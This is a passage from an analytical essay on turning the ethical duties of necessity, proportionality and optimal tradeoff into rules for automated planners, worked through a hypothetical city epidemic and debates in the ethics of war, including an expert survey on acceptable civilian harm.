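The verdict on home isolation looks wrong because the city counted only person-days, not unfairness. The city could instead record each kind of infringement separately and let one option displace another only if it is no worse on any kind and better on at least one. Both home isolation and the quarantine then pass, because the quarantine is less fair but takes fewer person-days. Each kind of infringement the modeller adds makes it harder for one option to displace another, so the test blocks fewer options. For the test to block the quarantine, somebody has to decide that its unfairness is worse than 5,000 additional person-days of restriction.

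### How close counts as equally effective

The stay-at-home order averts 50 more cases than testing and isolation together but requires 1,340,000 more person-days of restriction, or 26,800 for each additional case averted. The order would satisfy the rule as worded even if it averted only one additional case instead of 50.

Real evidence rarely shows that two measures are exactly equal. *Ethical aspects of directly observed treatment for tuberculosis* (Sagbakken, Frich and colleagues, 2013) cites a review of 11 trials, which found no evidence that watching patients swallow each dose had any important effect on cure or completion, compared with letting them take the drugs at home by themselves. Observation also placed heavy burdens on patients in Addis Ababa, who had to attend a clinic every day for the first two months. In a group of ten patients there, only one kept his regular job through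 six months of treatment. Compulsory observation therefore seems clearly to fail the necessity test, but trials can only show that a difference is probably too small to matter. If observed patients had done half a percentage point better, the practice would have passed the strict test.

Some frameworks allow for this in their wording. Kass, whose 2001 framework Allen and Selgelid quote, requires the less infringing option "assuming benefits are not significantly reduced". ten Have and colleagues report another of her criteria, which forbids coercive programmes when a less restrictive one would achieve "comparable goals". A planner needs a number for "significantly" and "comparable". Suppose that an alternative counts as equally effective if $e(y) \geq (1-t)\,e(x)$, where $t$ is the tolerance. The city's options then fare as follows:

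| Option | No tolerance | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | passes | passes | passes |
| Voluntary testing | passes | passes | passes |
| Home isolation | fails | fails | fails |
| Quarantine of the poor district | passes | passes | passes |
| Testing and isolation | passes | passes | fails |
| City-wide stay-at-home order | passes | fails | fails |

With a tolerance of 10%, an alternative counts as equally effective as the stay-at-home order if it averts at least 720 cases, and testing and isolation together avert 750. With a tolerance of 20%, an alternative to testing and isolation has to avert 600 cases, which is exactly the number averted by quarantining the poor district. The quarantine is then the most effective option left. It fails only when the tolerance reaches one third, because voluntary testing, which averts 400 cases, then counts as equally effective.

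Choosing a tolerance is a moral decision that facts about the epidemic don't settle. A 10% tolerance means accepting up to 80 more severe cases to spare the city a stay-at-home order. A fixed percentage is also crude, because the planner gives up the same share of the benefit whether this avoids a million person-days of restriction or only one.

Tolerances can also add up. At 20%, testing and isolation rule out the stay-at-home order, and the quarantine rules out testing and isolation. The city is left with the quarantine, which averts 25% fewer cases than the stay-at-home order, even though the rule was meant to tolerate a loss of only 20%. A programmer could prevent this by letting only options that pass the test rule out others. The stay-at-home order would then have to beat only the quarantine and the milder options, and it would pass, because the quarantine averts 600 cases and would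 need to avert 640 to rule it out. So even after officials agree on a tolerance, whether the planner may recommend confining 100,000 people for two weeks can depend on a programming detail that they may never hear about.

### Weighing in place of a threshold

The same difficulty arises in the ethics of self-defence. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, considers a man who can stop a would-be killer either by shooting her dead, with a 90% chance of success, or by disarming her and breaking her rib, with a 50% chance. If necessity means doing the least harm that has some chance of working, he has to choose the 50% option, which gives too little weight to his life. If it means only that no less harmful option has an equal or better chance of working, he may kill her even when disarming her would work 85% of the time, which gives too little weight to hers.

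Lazar also considers comparing options with a "similar or better" chance of success, a change inspired by the law of war. Article 57(3) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires forces choosing between targets of similar military advantage to attack the one that endangers civilians least. Lazar objects that someone must then define "similar", and that the same counterexamples reappear around the new threshold. The city's tolerances of 10% and 20% have this defect.

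In his own account, he compares options in pairs and asks whether the extra protection one gives justifies its extra harm. He weights harms morally, so an injury to a bystander counts for more than the same injury to the attacker. Suppose one option inflicts 10 units of weighted harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second option fails because it adds five units of harm to avert only four more.

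In the city example, the stay-at-home order passes under this account only if averting one severe case justifies 26,800 person-days of restriction. Testing and isolation together pass if averting a case justifies about 171 person-days, the added restriction per additional case averted compared with voluntary testing alone. These verdicts seem more sensible than those of the 20% tolerance, which removed the combination and kept the quarantine.

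But the planner now needs a rate of exchange between restriction and illness, so it must weigh harm against benefit, as proportionality also requires. Lazar shows that if doing no harm is one of the options, an intervention that satisfies his version of necessity is also proportionate, because it has already been compared with doing no harm. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, similarly calls necessity conditions comparative versions of proportionality, and notes that the alternatives to war often fail to achieve all the same goods. A planner can check necessity without weighing harm against benefit only when two options are equally effective, which is uncommon. A single fixed rate may not capture Lazar's account, since he describes the tradeoff as unstructured.

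### Experts who read the rule differently

Specialists can differ widely on what necessity means, as they did over banning trans fats, which medical research links to heart disease. Resnik (2010), in *Trans Fat Bans and Human Freedom*, applied the five conditions of Childress and colleagues to American bans on artificial trans fats in restaurant food. He argued that the bans might fail the necessity condition because education and mandatory labelling together might work equally well, though he acknowledged that this was an open question. Wilson and Dawson replied that necessity depends on whether another policy has a better balance of moral benefits over moral costs. They argued that Resnik had left out the people who would very probably die while officials waited to see whether labels worked.

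Allen and Selgelid find mistakes on both sides. Resnik counted only restrictions of freedom, much as the city counted only person-days. Wilson and Dawson compared policies by their overall balance instead of comparing equally effective policies. They also mixed infringement costs, which an intervention itself causes, with foregone benefits, which people lose when officials choose something less effective or wait. Only infringement costs count under the condition that Childress and colleagues state.

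Allen and Selgelid illustrate the second mistake with an education campaign that brings 10 units of benefit at a cost of 1, and a quarantine that brings 20 at a cost of 10. On their reading of Wilson and Dawson, education has the better balance, because it brings 10 units of benefit per unit of cost and quarantine brings only 2. The condition of Childress and colleagues favours neither policy, because the two are not equally effective. But if "balance" means benefits minus costs, a possibility Allen and Selgelid don't discuss, quarantine has the better balance, with a net benefit of 10 compared with 9 for education. If officials asked a programmer to encode "the best balance", the programmer would have to choose between dividing and subtracting, which give opposite recommendations in this case.

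Allen and Selgelid probably interpret Childress and colleagues correctly, since the tuberculosis example compares policies "all other things being equal". But Wilson and Dawson's reading seems the better account of the duty itself. Lazar's argument that necessity must account for differences in effectiveness gives their reading some support, although he was writing about self-defence and war.

Evidence about trans fats settles only part of the dispute. *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*, a modelling study of England, estimated that better labelling and the voluntary recipe changes that come with it would be at best half as effective as a total ban. *Proactive prevention*, a review of ways to prevent chronic disease, also identifies legislation as the most effective single measure. Compared with labelling, a total ban would therefore satisfy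 the duty of necessity at any tolerance below 50%. But Resnik was writing about restaurant bans. In the English model, a restaurant ban has about 40% of the effect of a total ban for the most affluent people and about 20% for the most disadvantaged, so labelling might do equally well or better. These results also depend on who eats where, which may differ between England and the United States.

The English study also shows that two policies with the same effectiveness, $e(x)$, can benefit different people. If labels mainly change what affluent people buy, the most disadvantaged would eat nearly as much trans fat as before.

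### When nobody knows whether the milder option works

Resnik concluded that governments should not introduce the bans until they had more evidence about the alternatives. Childress and colleagues also place the burden of proof on those who favour coercion, but make it lighter. Proponents must believe in good faith, and with supporting reasons, that coercion is necessary. In many contexts they don't have to try milder measures first.

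Allen and Selgelid reject this assignment of the burden. They argue that delay also leads to deaths, so those who want to wait must justify the benefits that people lose in the meantime. Anyone who opposes a measure because a milder one would work equally well should presumably have to show that it would. They conclude that a framework should favour neither side. In *Burden of proof in bioethics*, Koplin and Selgelid (2015) criticise a wider habit of treating one policy as the default and accepting it whenever its opponents fail to prove their case.

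A planner can't easily remain neutral about who bears the burden of proof, because it has to return a pass or a fail, and the same evidence can produce either result depending on where the burden falls. In the city, voluntary testing might avert between 250 and 550 severe cases, and home isolation between 450 and 700. Setting the quarantine aside, the question is whether testing makes isolation unnecessary. If the proponents of isolation bear the burden, its lowest figure must exceed the highest figure for testing, and isolation fails because 450 is less than 550. If the critics bear it, isolation fails only if the lowest figure for testing is at least as high as the highest for isolation. It passes easily, because 250 is far below 700. Isolation also passes on the central estimates, 600 against 400.

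Comparing the ends of two ranges is also poor statistics. Both ranges may be wide for the same reason, such as uncertainty about how infectious the disease is. Isolation could then avert more cases than testing in every plausible epidemic even though the ranges overlap. A planner can instead run both measures through the same simulated epidemics and count how often testing does at least as well. Officials still have to decide what percentage is enough to block isolation. That percentage sets the burden of proof, but it is explicit, so they can debate it.

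Allen and Selgelid suggest replacing pass-or-fail conditions with a scale on which interventions are more or less acceptable, taking into account the degree of confidence in the evidence. This avoids false precision about individual cases, but it does not help guarantee that a planner never recommends an impermissible intervention, because a scale rules out nothing until somebody chooses the point below which an option is impermissible.

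Sometimes the planner can avoid the choice by adding a staged option, such as voluntary testing for two weeks followed by compulsory isolation if too few people come forward. The city then learns which measure works, but it accepts any infections that isolation would have prevented in those two weeks.

### Options that nobody listed

The necessity test also depends on which options the planner compares. Allen and Selgelid argue, for example, that if the goal is simply to protect public health, and a quarantine and extra medicines serve it equally well, the test might permit only the less infringing one. Doing both would be better, because quarantine prevents infections while medicines help people who are already ill. They propose applying the test only between measures with the same specific aim.

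A planner can instead treat each combination as an option with its own benefit and infringement, as the city did with testing and isolation. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and leaving one out can change the verdicts. If the city's table had not included testing and isolation together, the stay-at-home order would pass with a tolerance of 10%, even though the order and the epidemic would be the same, because the next best alternative averts only 600 cases and 720 are required. The table also omits testing combined with the district quarantine, and voluntary isolation with full pay, and either might displace another option.

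Under the basic rule, a fail is more conclusive than a pass. One better alternative is enough to show that an intervention is unnecessary, and adding more options cannot reverse that result. A pass shows only that the action set contains no better alternative, so adding one would change the pass to a fail.

It is also unclear whose options belong in the set. *Necessity and Other-Defence* considers an attack that one person can stop only by inflicting five units of harm, while another can stop it by inflicting three. If each person need only consider their own options, the first may inflict five. If the point of necessity is to spare the target, the first should leave the defence to the second, provided the second is able and willing to act. The paper argues for the latter view, with an exception for defenders who cannot know that help will come. If the same holds in public health, it is impermissible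 for a city to impose compulsory isolation when the national government will pay people to isolate voluntarily, with equal effect. A planner that considers only the city's own powers could therefore wrongly recommend compulsory isolation.

Whether an intervention is necessary also depends on how its goal is described. The article discusses a rescuer who can save one victim by killing an attacker, or a different victim by breaking another attacker's finger. It reports the philosopher Kieran Oberman's view that the goal is to save a life, which makes the killing unnecessary because breaking a finger would also save one. On the article's own view, the two rescues are different goals, and the duty of necessity doesn't determine which to pursue. A health agency must also choose how to describe its planner's goal. If the goal is to prevent severe cases of one disease, a quarantine is compared only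 with other measures against that disease. If the goal is to prevent severe illness in general, the quarantine is also compared with cancer screening and influenza vaccination, and is much less likely to count as necessary.

Perhaps a planner need not consider every option. Lazar describes a defender who shoots an attacker without knowing that a hidden button under his desk would have raised a barrier between them. Lazar judges necessity by the evidence available to a reasonable person in the defender's position, so the shooting counts as necessary. Otherwise hardly any killing in self-defence would be necessary, since there is nearly always some perfectly placed shot that would disable the attacker without killing her. By this standard, a planner's recommendation can satisfy necessity even if there was a better option that nobody could reasonably have known about. But paying people to isolate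 is a familiar idea, so a city that left it out should have known about it. The planner cannot determine from its action set whether a reasonable agency would have included other options.

The best reply on behalf of planners is that committees have the same problem and handle it worse. A committee also judges necessity relative to the options it has thought of, and there may be only five or six. A planner can generate thousands of variants of each measure, such as starting later, covering a smaller area or running alongside another measure, then apply the necessity test to all of them and record the results. It will probably find milder alternatives that a committee would have missed, and each one shows, as far as the world model is right, that the more infringing measure is unnecessary.

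A large search may lead the planner to block a measure that the city needs. If the simulator's estimates contain random errors, some of the thousands of mild variants will look as effective as a stricter measure only because the simulator overestimates their effect. Officials can reduce this risk by retesting any variants that displace a stricter measure, preferably in a different model. A search over known measures also won't find new kinds of measures. For example, trying every level of school closure from 0% to 100% never produces the idea of paying people to isolate.

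The record of the search partly makes up for this. It gives proponents of a coercive measure the kind of supporting reasons that Childress and colleagues ask for, and it shows critics which alternatives the planner compared. Someone who notices that voluntary isolation with full pay is missing can add it and run the test again.

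## The duty of proportionality

The duty of proportionality forbids an intervention that would do more harm than its goal is worth, even if nothing milder would achieve that goal. For example, if confining a city for a year were the only way to prevent a single severe case of influenza, the order would pass the necessity test but violate proportionality.

In public health, the duty of proportionality is Childress and colleagues' condition that the probable health benefits outweigh the infringement. *Teaching seven principles for public health ethics* (Schröder-Bäck, Duncan and colleagues, 2014) presents it as both a norm and a method, neither of which includes a number. In the method, students argue through a case by weighing its good effects against its bad ones.

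The law of war has its own duty of proportionality, which covers attacks that a planner recommends to an army. Article 51(5)(b) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes such an attack a war crime only if the harm is "clearly excessive". An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal periodical, reports the view that the word "clearly" reflects a concern about how much civilian harm should expose someone to prosecution. A planner that used the Rome Statute's standard as its rule could therefore recommend attacks that the Protocol prohibits.

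These wordings set different thresholds. A benefit outweighs a harm if it is greater at all, but a harm can be somewhat greater than the benefit without being "excessive" in the ordinary sense. The philosopher McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, describes a common moral view stricter than both, which allows harming an innocent person to protect others only if the harm prevented is substantially greater than the harm inflicted.

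### Liable people and bystanders

McMahan also distinguishes two kinds of proportionality, based on whether the person harmed is liable to harm. For McMahan, a person is liable if they are morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm to somebody else. A man who attacks a stranger is liable to the harm needed to stop him, up to a limit, and narrow proportionality forbids exceeding that limit. Wide proportionality protects people who are not liable, such as a bystander whom the defender's bullet might also hit. The bystander has done nothing that justifies harming her, so the defender can justify it only as the lesser evil.

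Narrow and wide proportionality need different rules. If $h_p$ is the harm to person $p$ and $\ell_p$ is the most harm $p$ is liable to, narrow proportionality requires $h_p \leq \ell_p$ for each liable person separately. Wide proportionality compares the total harm to bystanders with the good the act does. McMahan holds that an act can exceed a narrow limit and still be permissible if the additional harm is the lesser evil, but that an act that fails wide proportionality is always impermissible. A guarantee therefore has to include the wide rule.

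Checking liable people one at a time also misses cases where harming all of them would be disproportionate. McMahan believes that the Falkland Islands belong to Britain, but that the Falklands War would have been disproportionate if keeping them had required killing 100,000 Argentine soldiers. The law of war sets no such limit, because its proportionality rule covers only harm to civilians.

The city's table of options leaves out liability. A man who knows he is infectious and insists on going to a crowded wedding is arguably liable to a few days' confinement at home. His healthy neighbours are not, but the stay-at-home order confines them too, and the table counts each of their 14 days at home the same as one of his. According to McMahan, it also matters whether an act harms the same people it benefits. A city-wide order restricts people partly to protect them, while quarantining the poor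 district may restrict 15,000 people largely to protect everyone else.

### A cap on harm per unit of benefit

The obvious way to turn proportionality into an operational rule is to cap the infringement that each unit of benefit can justify:

$$i(x) \leq k\,e(x)$$

Suppose the city council sets $k$ at 2,000 restricted person-days per severe case averted. The stay-at-home order then passes, because 1,400,000 person-days divided by 800 cases is 1,750. All the other options pass easily. Home isolation requires about 83 person-days per case, testing and isolation together require 80, and the quarantine of the poor district requires 75, the lowest ratio of any compulsory measure.

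The order has little room for error. It might avert 700 to 850 cases, and at 700 it takes exactly 2,000 person-days per case. If it averted only 650, the council would have broken its own cap without knowing it. Chapa, in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, asks whether proportionality depends on the evidence available to the decision-maker at the time or on the actual outcome. The Protocol refers to expected harm and anticipated advantage, which suggests the first answer. A planner could not apply the second, because it has to make its recommendation before anyone knows the outcome.

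All these ratios compare an option with doing nothing. The order looks very different beside the other measures:

| Stay-at-home order compared with | Extra cases averted | Extra restricted person-days | Person-days per extra case | Cap of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 800 | 1,400,000 | 1,750 | passes |
| Voluntary testing | 400 | 1,400,000 | 3,500 | fails |
| Home isolation | 200 | 1,350,000 | 6,750 | fails |
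| Quarantine of the poor district | 200 | 1,355,000 | 6,775 | fails |
| Testing and isolation | 50 | 1,340,000 | 26,800 | fails |

The order passes only in the first comparison. Testing and isolation would avert 750 cases with a small fraction of the restriction. Including those cases in the order's average hides how much more restriction is needed to avert the last 50.

The rule does not specify which comparison is right, a problem McMahan also discusses for war. Measuring the good an act does requires knowing what would happen without it, and the agent would always do something else instead, even if only stand still. Philosophers have proposed comparing a war with what the state would most likely have done otherwise, or with one of the permissible things it might have done. McMahan finds objections to these proposals that seem decisive, and he doubts that any general formula exists, because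 different comparisons are relevant in different cases.

Suppose a city council considers the order when testing and isolation are already in force. The order passes the proportionality test, at 1,750 person-days per case, if "doing nothing" means having no measures at all, but fails, at 26,800, if it means keeping the present policy. The programmer who defined this baseline has therefore decided whether the planner may recommend the order.

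The stay-at-home order passes both the strict necessity test and a proportionality cap on the average burden per case averted. A planner with both rules could therefore recommend confining 100,000 people for two weeks to avert 50 more cases than testing and isolation would. Leaving the comparison with milder options to necessity, as McMahan does, would not prevent this. The council would have to cap the marginal burden, meaning the burden imposed for each additional case averted. Like the necessity test, a marginal cap depends on the action set, so the order would pass if nobody had listed the milder measures.

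Lawyers disagree in a similar way about whether to judge each attack or the campaign as a whole. According to *JUSTICE*, attacking states generally prefer to judge the campaign, because attacks that harm fewer civilians can then offset attacks that harm more. The Protocol's phrase "concrete and direct" seems to favour judging each attack, while the Rome Statute refers to the "overall" advantage. Judging each attack is the stricter method. McMahan notes that, in the simplest cases, a war is proportionate if every act in it is proportionate. The reverse is false, because a campaign with low average harm can include one attack that killed forty people for almost no military advantage.

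### Who sets the cap and what it counts

The city's cap of 2,000 person-days of closure per severe case cannot be derived from epidemiology. If the cap were 1,500, the stay-at-home order would exceed it even on average. The prices in the tool by Mai and colleagues imply a rate of about 55,600 person-days per death, which matches the city's cap only if about one severe case in 28 is fatal.

The cap also needs a common unit for harms of different kinds. The quarantine of the poor district again does well because the table leaves out unfairness. The modeller could give extra weight to days of restriction in that district, but the quarantine would not fail until each counted as about 27 ordinary days. People who object to confining a poor district for everyone else's benefit object to how the city chose whom to confine. They probably don't believe that a day at home is 27 times worse there, so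 a separate hard constraint against discriminatory measures would express their objection better.

A city's modeller may leave some harms out of the calculation, since even specialists can overlook them. *Proportionality and combat trauma* (2024) argues that philosophers writing about proportionality in war have overlooked the psychological harm that combatants are likely to suffer from having to fight and kill, although it is one of the most certain harms of war.

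Military planners have an additional difficulty, because military advantage is not good in itself. McMahan imagines two matched scales, one for harm to civilians and one for military advantage, with an attack allowed only if its advantage ranks higher than its harm by some margin. The scales would have to give an advantage the same value in every war. Suppose that raising Britain's chance of victory in the Falklands by one percentage point would not have justified a certain number of civilian deaths. By the same scales, raising the Allies' chance of victory in the Second World War by one point would not have justified that number of deaths either, which McMahan considers clearly mistaken.

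McMahan's main objection is that an advantage is only as valuable as what it helps to achieve. A military advantage for Nazi Germany could not justify killing bystanders, because it served a bad end. If this is right, the legal rule is unsound, because a planner could apply it perfectly for an army with an unjust cause and still recommend mostly impermissible attacks. The rule would not reveal this, because it mentions the advantage of an attack but not the aims of the war.

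The legal rule cannot support the guarantee, but there may still be good reasons to keep it. McMahan suspects that it sometimes restrains soldiers fighting for an unjust cause, for example by leading one of them to spare a tank when destroying it would kill 100 civilians. Defenders of the legal rule argue that a rule that condemned nearly everything such soldiers did would restrain them less.

### What experts say when they have to name a number

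Sloane (2014), in *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, complains that commentators on war constantly use the term "proportionality" but rarely define it precisely. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested whether people apply the term in the same way despite its vagueness. The participants were 289 academics who work on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, report the results in detail.

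Each participant read about two possible air attacks by a country defending itself against an unjust invasion. One target was the enemy's headquarters, which had considerable strategic value, and the other was a fairly small air base. Both were near densely populated areas. Participants also read that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so that they would judge proportionality and not necessity. They could answer that an attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths, or permissible up to a number of deaths that they had to name. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer.

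The table gives the median answer of those who named a number, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

| Most civilian deaths allowed | Academics | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy headquarters | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (30 to 200) | 47.5 (10 to 100) |
| Small air base | 50 (15 to 100) | 50 (20 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

Even the middle half of the academics' answers on the headquarters spans a factor of ten. Statman and colleagues proposed that a group agrees well enough if this range is no wider than the median. They divided the academics into Americans and others, and the officers into Americans and Israelis, but no group met the standard. The academics from outside the United States came closest, with a range 1.15 times the median for the headquarters. The American officers were furthest from it, at 5.43 times. American experts tended to allow more deaths than the others,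 and to disagree more among themselves. Combat experience made no real difference to the officers' answers, nor did field of study to the academics' answers.

The experts understood the principle in general terms. They chose the extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they allowed more deaths for the more valuable target. The public's answers did not differ reliably between the targets. The academics were somewhat sensitive to the order in which they read the two cases, an irrelevant detail, but the officers showed no detectable order effect.

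Only 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers gave a number for the headquarters, so the table covers a minority of the experts.

### Missing standard or human error

These results may mean that programmers have no settled standard to encode. A cap needs a coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths. The researchers had hoped that experts would help them find it, but Sulitzeanu-Kenan says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, an article about the experiment, that "nobody can actually say what this number should be". *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the experiment, also doubts that experts can give practical guidance. It proposes looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses more on good character than on rules.

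The results may instead reflect human error, which a fixed rule would reduce. The order in which two cases are presented should not affect how many deaths are acceptable, and under a fixed rule it wouldn't. Statman and colleagues also cite research showing that people become less sensitive to differences between numbers as the numbers grow. An academic who answers 500 may therefore have no considered moral disagreement with one who answers 300.

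Some of the disagreement may be about facts rather than morals. In a reply printed with the 2019 report, the legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes it partly to the vagueness of the rule, partly to conflicting moral intuitions, and partly to different estimates of the military advantage. The description said only that attacking the headquarters would have considerable value, so two experts who agreed exactly on the right rate of exchange could have named different numbers because one imagined a greater advantage. Shared estimates would remove this part of the disagreement, and Kremnitzer recommends expressing the advantage in lives saved wherever possible.

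The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed. A useful follow-up would be to tell the experts how many lives the attack was likely to save and see whether their answers converged. Random mistakes probably don't explain all of the disagreement, since they wouldn't make Americans as a group more permissive than other experts. The officers also disagreed widely, even though irrelevant details had no detectable effect on their answers.

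There may be a correct cap even though experts disagree about it, but their disagreement leaves a programmer with no way to confirm that a given cap is right. A fixed rule would be more consistent than the experts, which is an advantage if their differences are mostly noise, but it would also repeat any mistake in the cap. If the rule allowed up to 125 deaths in an attack on the headquarters and the correct limit was 50, the planner would wrongly allow every such attack with 51 to 125 deaths.

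Experts agree more about extreme cases. In their closing proposals, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman report broad agreement that attacks are permissible when civilian harm is very small relative to their military value, and impermissible when it is far too large. A planner that blocked everything in the second category would avoid the worst recommendations, but the disputed cases in between would remain unresolved. Allowing only attacks in the first category would bring the planner closer to soundness, but it would block many attacks that may be permissible. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman warn that holding back in doubtful cases also has a moral downside, because it can leave a country's own civilians exposed to attack. They tentatively suggest that states hold back in such cases only when their existence is not at stake.

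### Numerical limits and who does the counting

A numerical limit could be a useful check on commanders even if nobody knows the ideal number. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman note that soldiers and officers usually become more permissive about force in wartime, when it seems necessary to protect their own side. A limit that a government sets in calmer conditions would not change under that pressure, and a superior could easily check whether a commander had kept to it. Kremnitzer suggests testing one's judgement of an attack by asking how many deaths among one's own civilians would seem justified if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. The same test could help in setting a limit.

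Commanders might mistake the limit for an allowance. With a limit of 30 deaths, an attack that would probably kill 29 people might seem approved in advance, even if its target were almost worthless. The limit should therefore only rule out attacks, and every attack below it should still need a judgement about proportionality.

Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar who replied to Statman and colleagues, describes a view on which the law uses a vague term deliberately and protects civilians mainly by requiring care, so the search for a number misunderstands the principle. Commanders must gather intelligence, plan to keep civilian harm as low as possible, give warnings where they can, and investigate afterwards. Cohen adds that international courts have never convicted anyone for excessive civilian harm alone. In the few convictions for breaking the proportionality rule, the defendants had also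 failed to take full precautions. A planner could check some of these precautions more easily than whether harm is excessive, but an army can take every precaution and still launch an attack that kills far too many people for what it gains.

Limits also depend on who estimates the deaths. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) argues that agents built on large language models could take over this kind of interpretive work. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary language, divides it into steps, seeks more data when needed, and interprets conflicting reports. Davidovic argues that the features that attract armies to these agents also leave human judgement with little effect in the parts of targeting where the agents operate.

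For example, one report might indicate that a building is empty while another suggests that families are sheltering there. An agent could reconcile the reports and give the commander a single estimate of civilian deaths to compare with the limit. The commander would still make the final decision, but it would depend on the agent's judgment about whether people were in the building.

Current proposals for governing military AI require human judgement suited to the context. Davidovic concludes that some AI agents, particularly those that combine battlefield data or help to manage lethal operations, cannot meet this requirement, and that armies cannot justifiably use them under current or foreseeable conditions. Davidovic bases this conclusion on how the agents work rather than on a record of failures. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies already use agents in these ways, although an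 American defence strategy of January 2026 includes plans to develop them for battle management and decision support.

The experiment weakens one reason for protecting human judgement, that experts reliably know how much civilian harm is excessive. It gives no reason to trust an agent's estimates, because all the participants were given the same description of the facts and did not have to decide which reports to believe. A fixed cap cannot correct a wrong estimate either. If the limit is 30 deaths and the agent estimates 20, the cap allows the attack even if 60 people are sheltering in the building.

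## Optimal tradeoffs among several values

A cap on harm rules out some options but can leave several to choose from. All of the city's measures stay under the council's cap of 2,000 restricted person-days per severe case averted when compared with doing nothing, so the council still has to pick one. The duty of optimal tradeoff requires choosing the option that best balances values that no option fully serves.

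### The Pareto front

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A planner with several objectives can first discard every dominated option, and the options that remain form the Pareto front. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) defines optimal policies by dominance because a single policy generally cannot do best on several conflicting objectives at once.

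Suppose the city has two objectives, to avert severe cases and to restrict people as little as possible. Ignoring monetary cost, voluntary testing dominates doing nothing, because it averts 400 cases and restricts nobody. The quarantine of the poor district dominates home isolation, which is also why home isolation failed the necessity test. This leaves four options on the Pareto front: voluntary testing, the district quarantine, testing and isolation together, and the city-wide stay-at-home order.

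As before, home isolation returns to the front if the city also counts fairness as an objective. With enough objectives, the front excludes almost nothing. The front also depends on the world model. If the stay-at-home order averted only 700 cases, the bottom of its range, testing and isolation would dominate it.

### Choosing from the front

The usual method is a weighted sum. Let $w$ be the number of restricted person-days that officials judge worth imposing to avert one severe case. The planner picks the option with the highest score:

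$$w\,e(x) - i(x)$$

| Value of $w$ | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below about 171 | Voluntary testing |
| About 171 to 26,800 | Testing and isolation |
| Above 26,800 | City-wide stay-at-home order |

The boundaries are the figures from Lazar's pairwise comparisons, the added restriction for each additional case averted.

The wide middle range is a point in favour of weighting, because one official might set $w$ at 200 and another at 20,000, and the planner would give both the same advice. The council's figure of 2,000 is also in this range. Used as a weight, it selects testing and isolation, although as a cap on the average burden it also allowed the stay-at-home order.

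No value of $w$ selects the district quarantine, because it beats testing alone only if $w$ is above 225 and beats testing and isolation only if $w$ is below 100. This is a general limitation of weighted sums. If you plot the options on a graph, with cases averted on one axis and restriction on the other, a weighted sum can select only those on the outer edge of the shape they form, not any that lie in a dent. Here the excluded option happens to be one that many people would reject anyway. But if the city chose the 15,000 residents by lottery, the quarantine would be much fairer, and a weighted sum of these two objectives would still never select it.

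Home isolation has the same problem, even after fairness puts it back on the front. It beats testing alone only if $w$ is above 250, and beats testing and isolation only if $w$ is below about 67, so no value of $w$ makes it best. To be best, it would need another advantage over both, worth at least 15,700 person-days. Privacy might be one, since both alternatives involve testing people, but the city would have to count privacy and give it a weight.

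Officials can instead rank the objectives in strict order, as Grandi and colleagues do with their levels of values. If health comes first, the planner recommends the stay-at-home order, even if the order would avert only one more case than testing and isolation. It recommends testing alone if liberty comes first. The planner never chooses the options in between unless officials add a target. For example, it chooses the district quarantine if the target is to avert at least 600 cases with as little restriction as possible.

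*Epidemic Decision-making System Based Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2023) combines a weighted sum with thresholds. Its planner adds a health score to an economic score, but the total is zero if infections or deaths pass set limits. If no action can bring both back under the limits within a round, every action scores zero for that round. The planner then has no basis for choosing between a lockdown and doing nothing when the epidemic is at its worst, unless it predicts different scores in later rounds.

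A planner can also show officials the whole front and let them choose, which suits cases where nobody can state a weight in advance. The preferred tradeoff is "typically unpredictable and can evolve over time", according to *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Officials who choose testing and isolation over testing alone reveal that their $w$ is at least 171, and a program could try to learn their values from many such choices. But the city's front includes the quarantine of the poor district. If showing an option counts as recommending it, this planner breaks the guarantee unless a hard constraint has already removed the quarantine.

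### Epidemic planners with several objectives

*Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) computed a Pareto front for Belgium's exit from its first lockdown, which ended on 4 May 2020. The planner aimed to minimize both hospital admissions and lost social contacts. Each week it set the share of normal work, school and leisure contacts that people could have. The simulator, based on a model that had informed Belgian policy, followed ten age groups until the end of August.

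The method of Reymond and colleagues needs no weights on the objectives. A single neural network receives the current state, the time left and the total the user wants for each objective, and outputs the week's action. To train it, the program runs many policies, records the totals each one reached, and teaches the network to reproduce the best of them. Reymond and colleagues point out that this method can find a front of any shape, including options in the front's dents, which could not be found with the linear weights used in an earlier study.

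The learned policies dominated nearly all of the 100 fixed policies they were compared with, each of which kept one level of restriction throughout. In some cases they led to over 20,000 fewer hospital admissions for the same number of lost contacts. Anyone who cares only about these two objectives should welcome that improvement, whatever weights they use. But the planner counted a missed staff meeting the same as a missed visit to a dying parent, and the policies optimized only to reduce hospital admissions led each person to lose more than a thousand contacts over four months.

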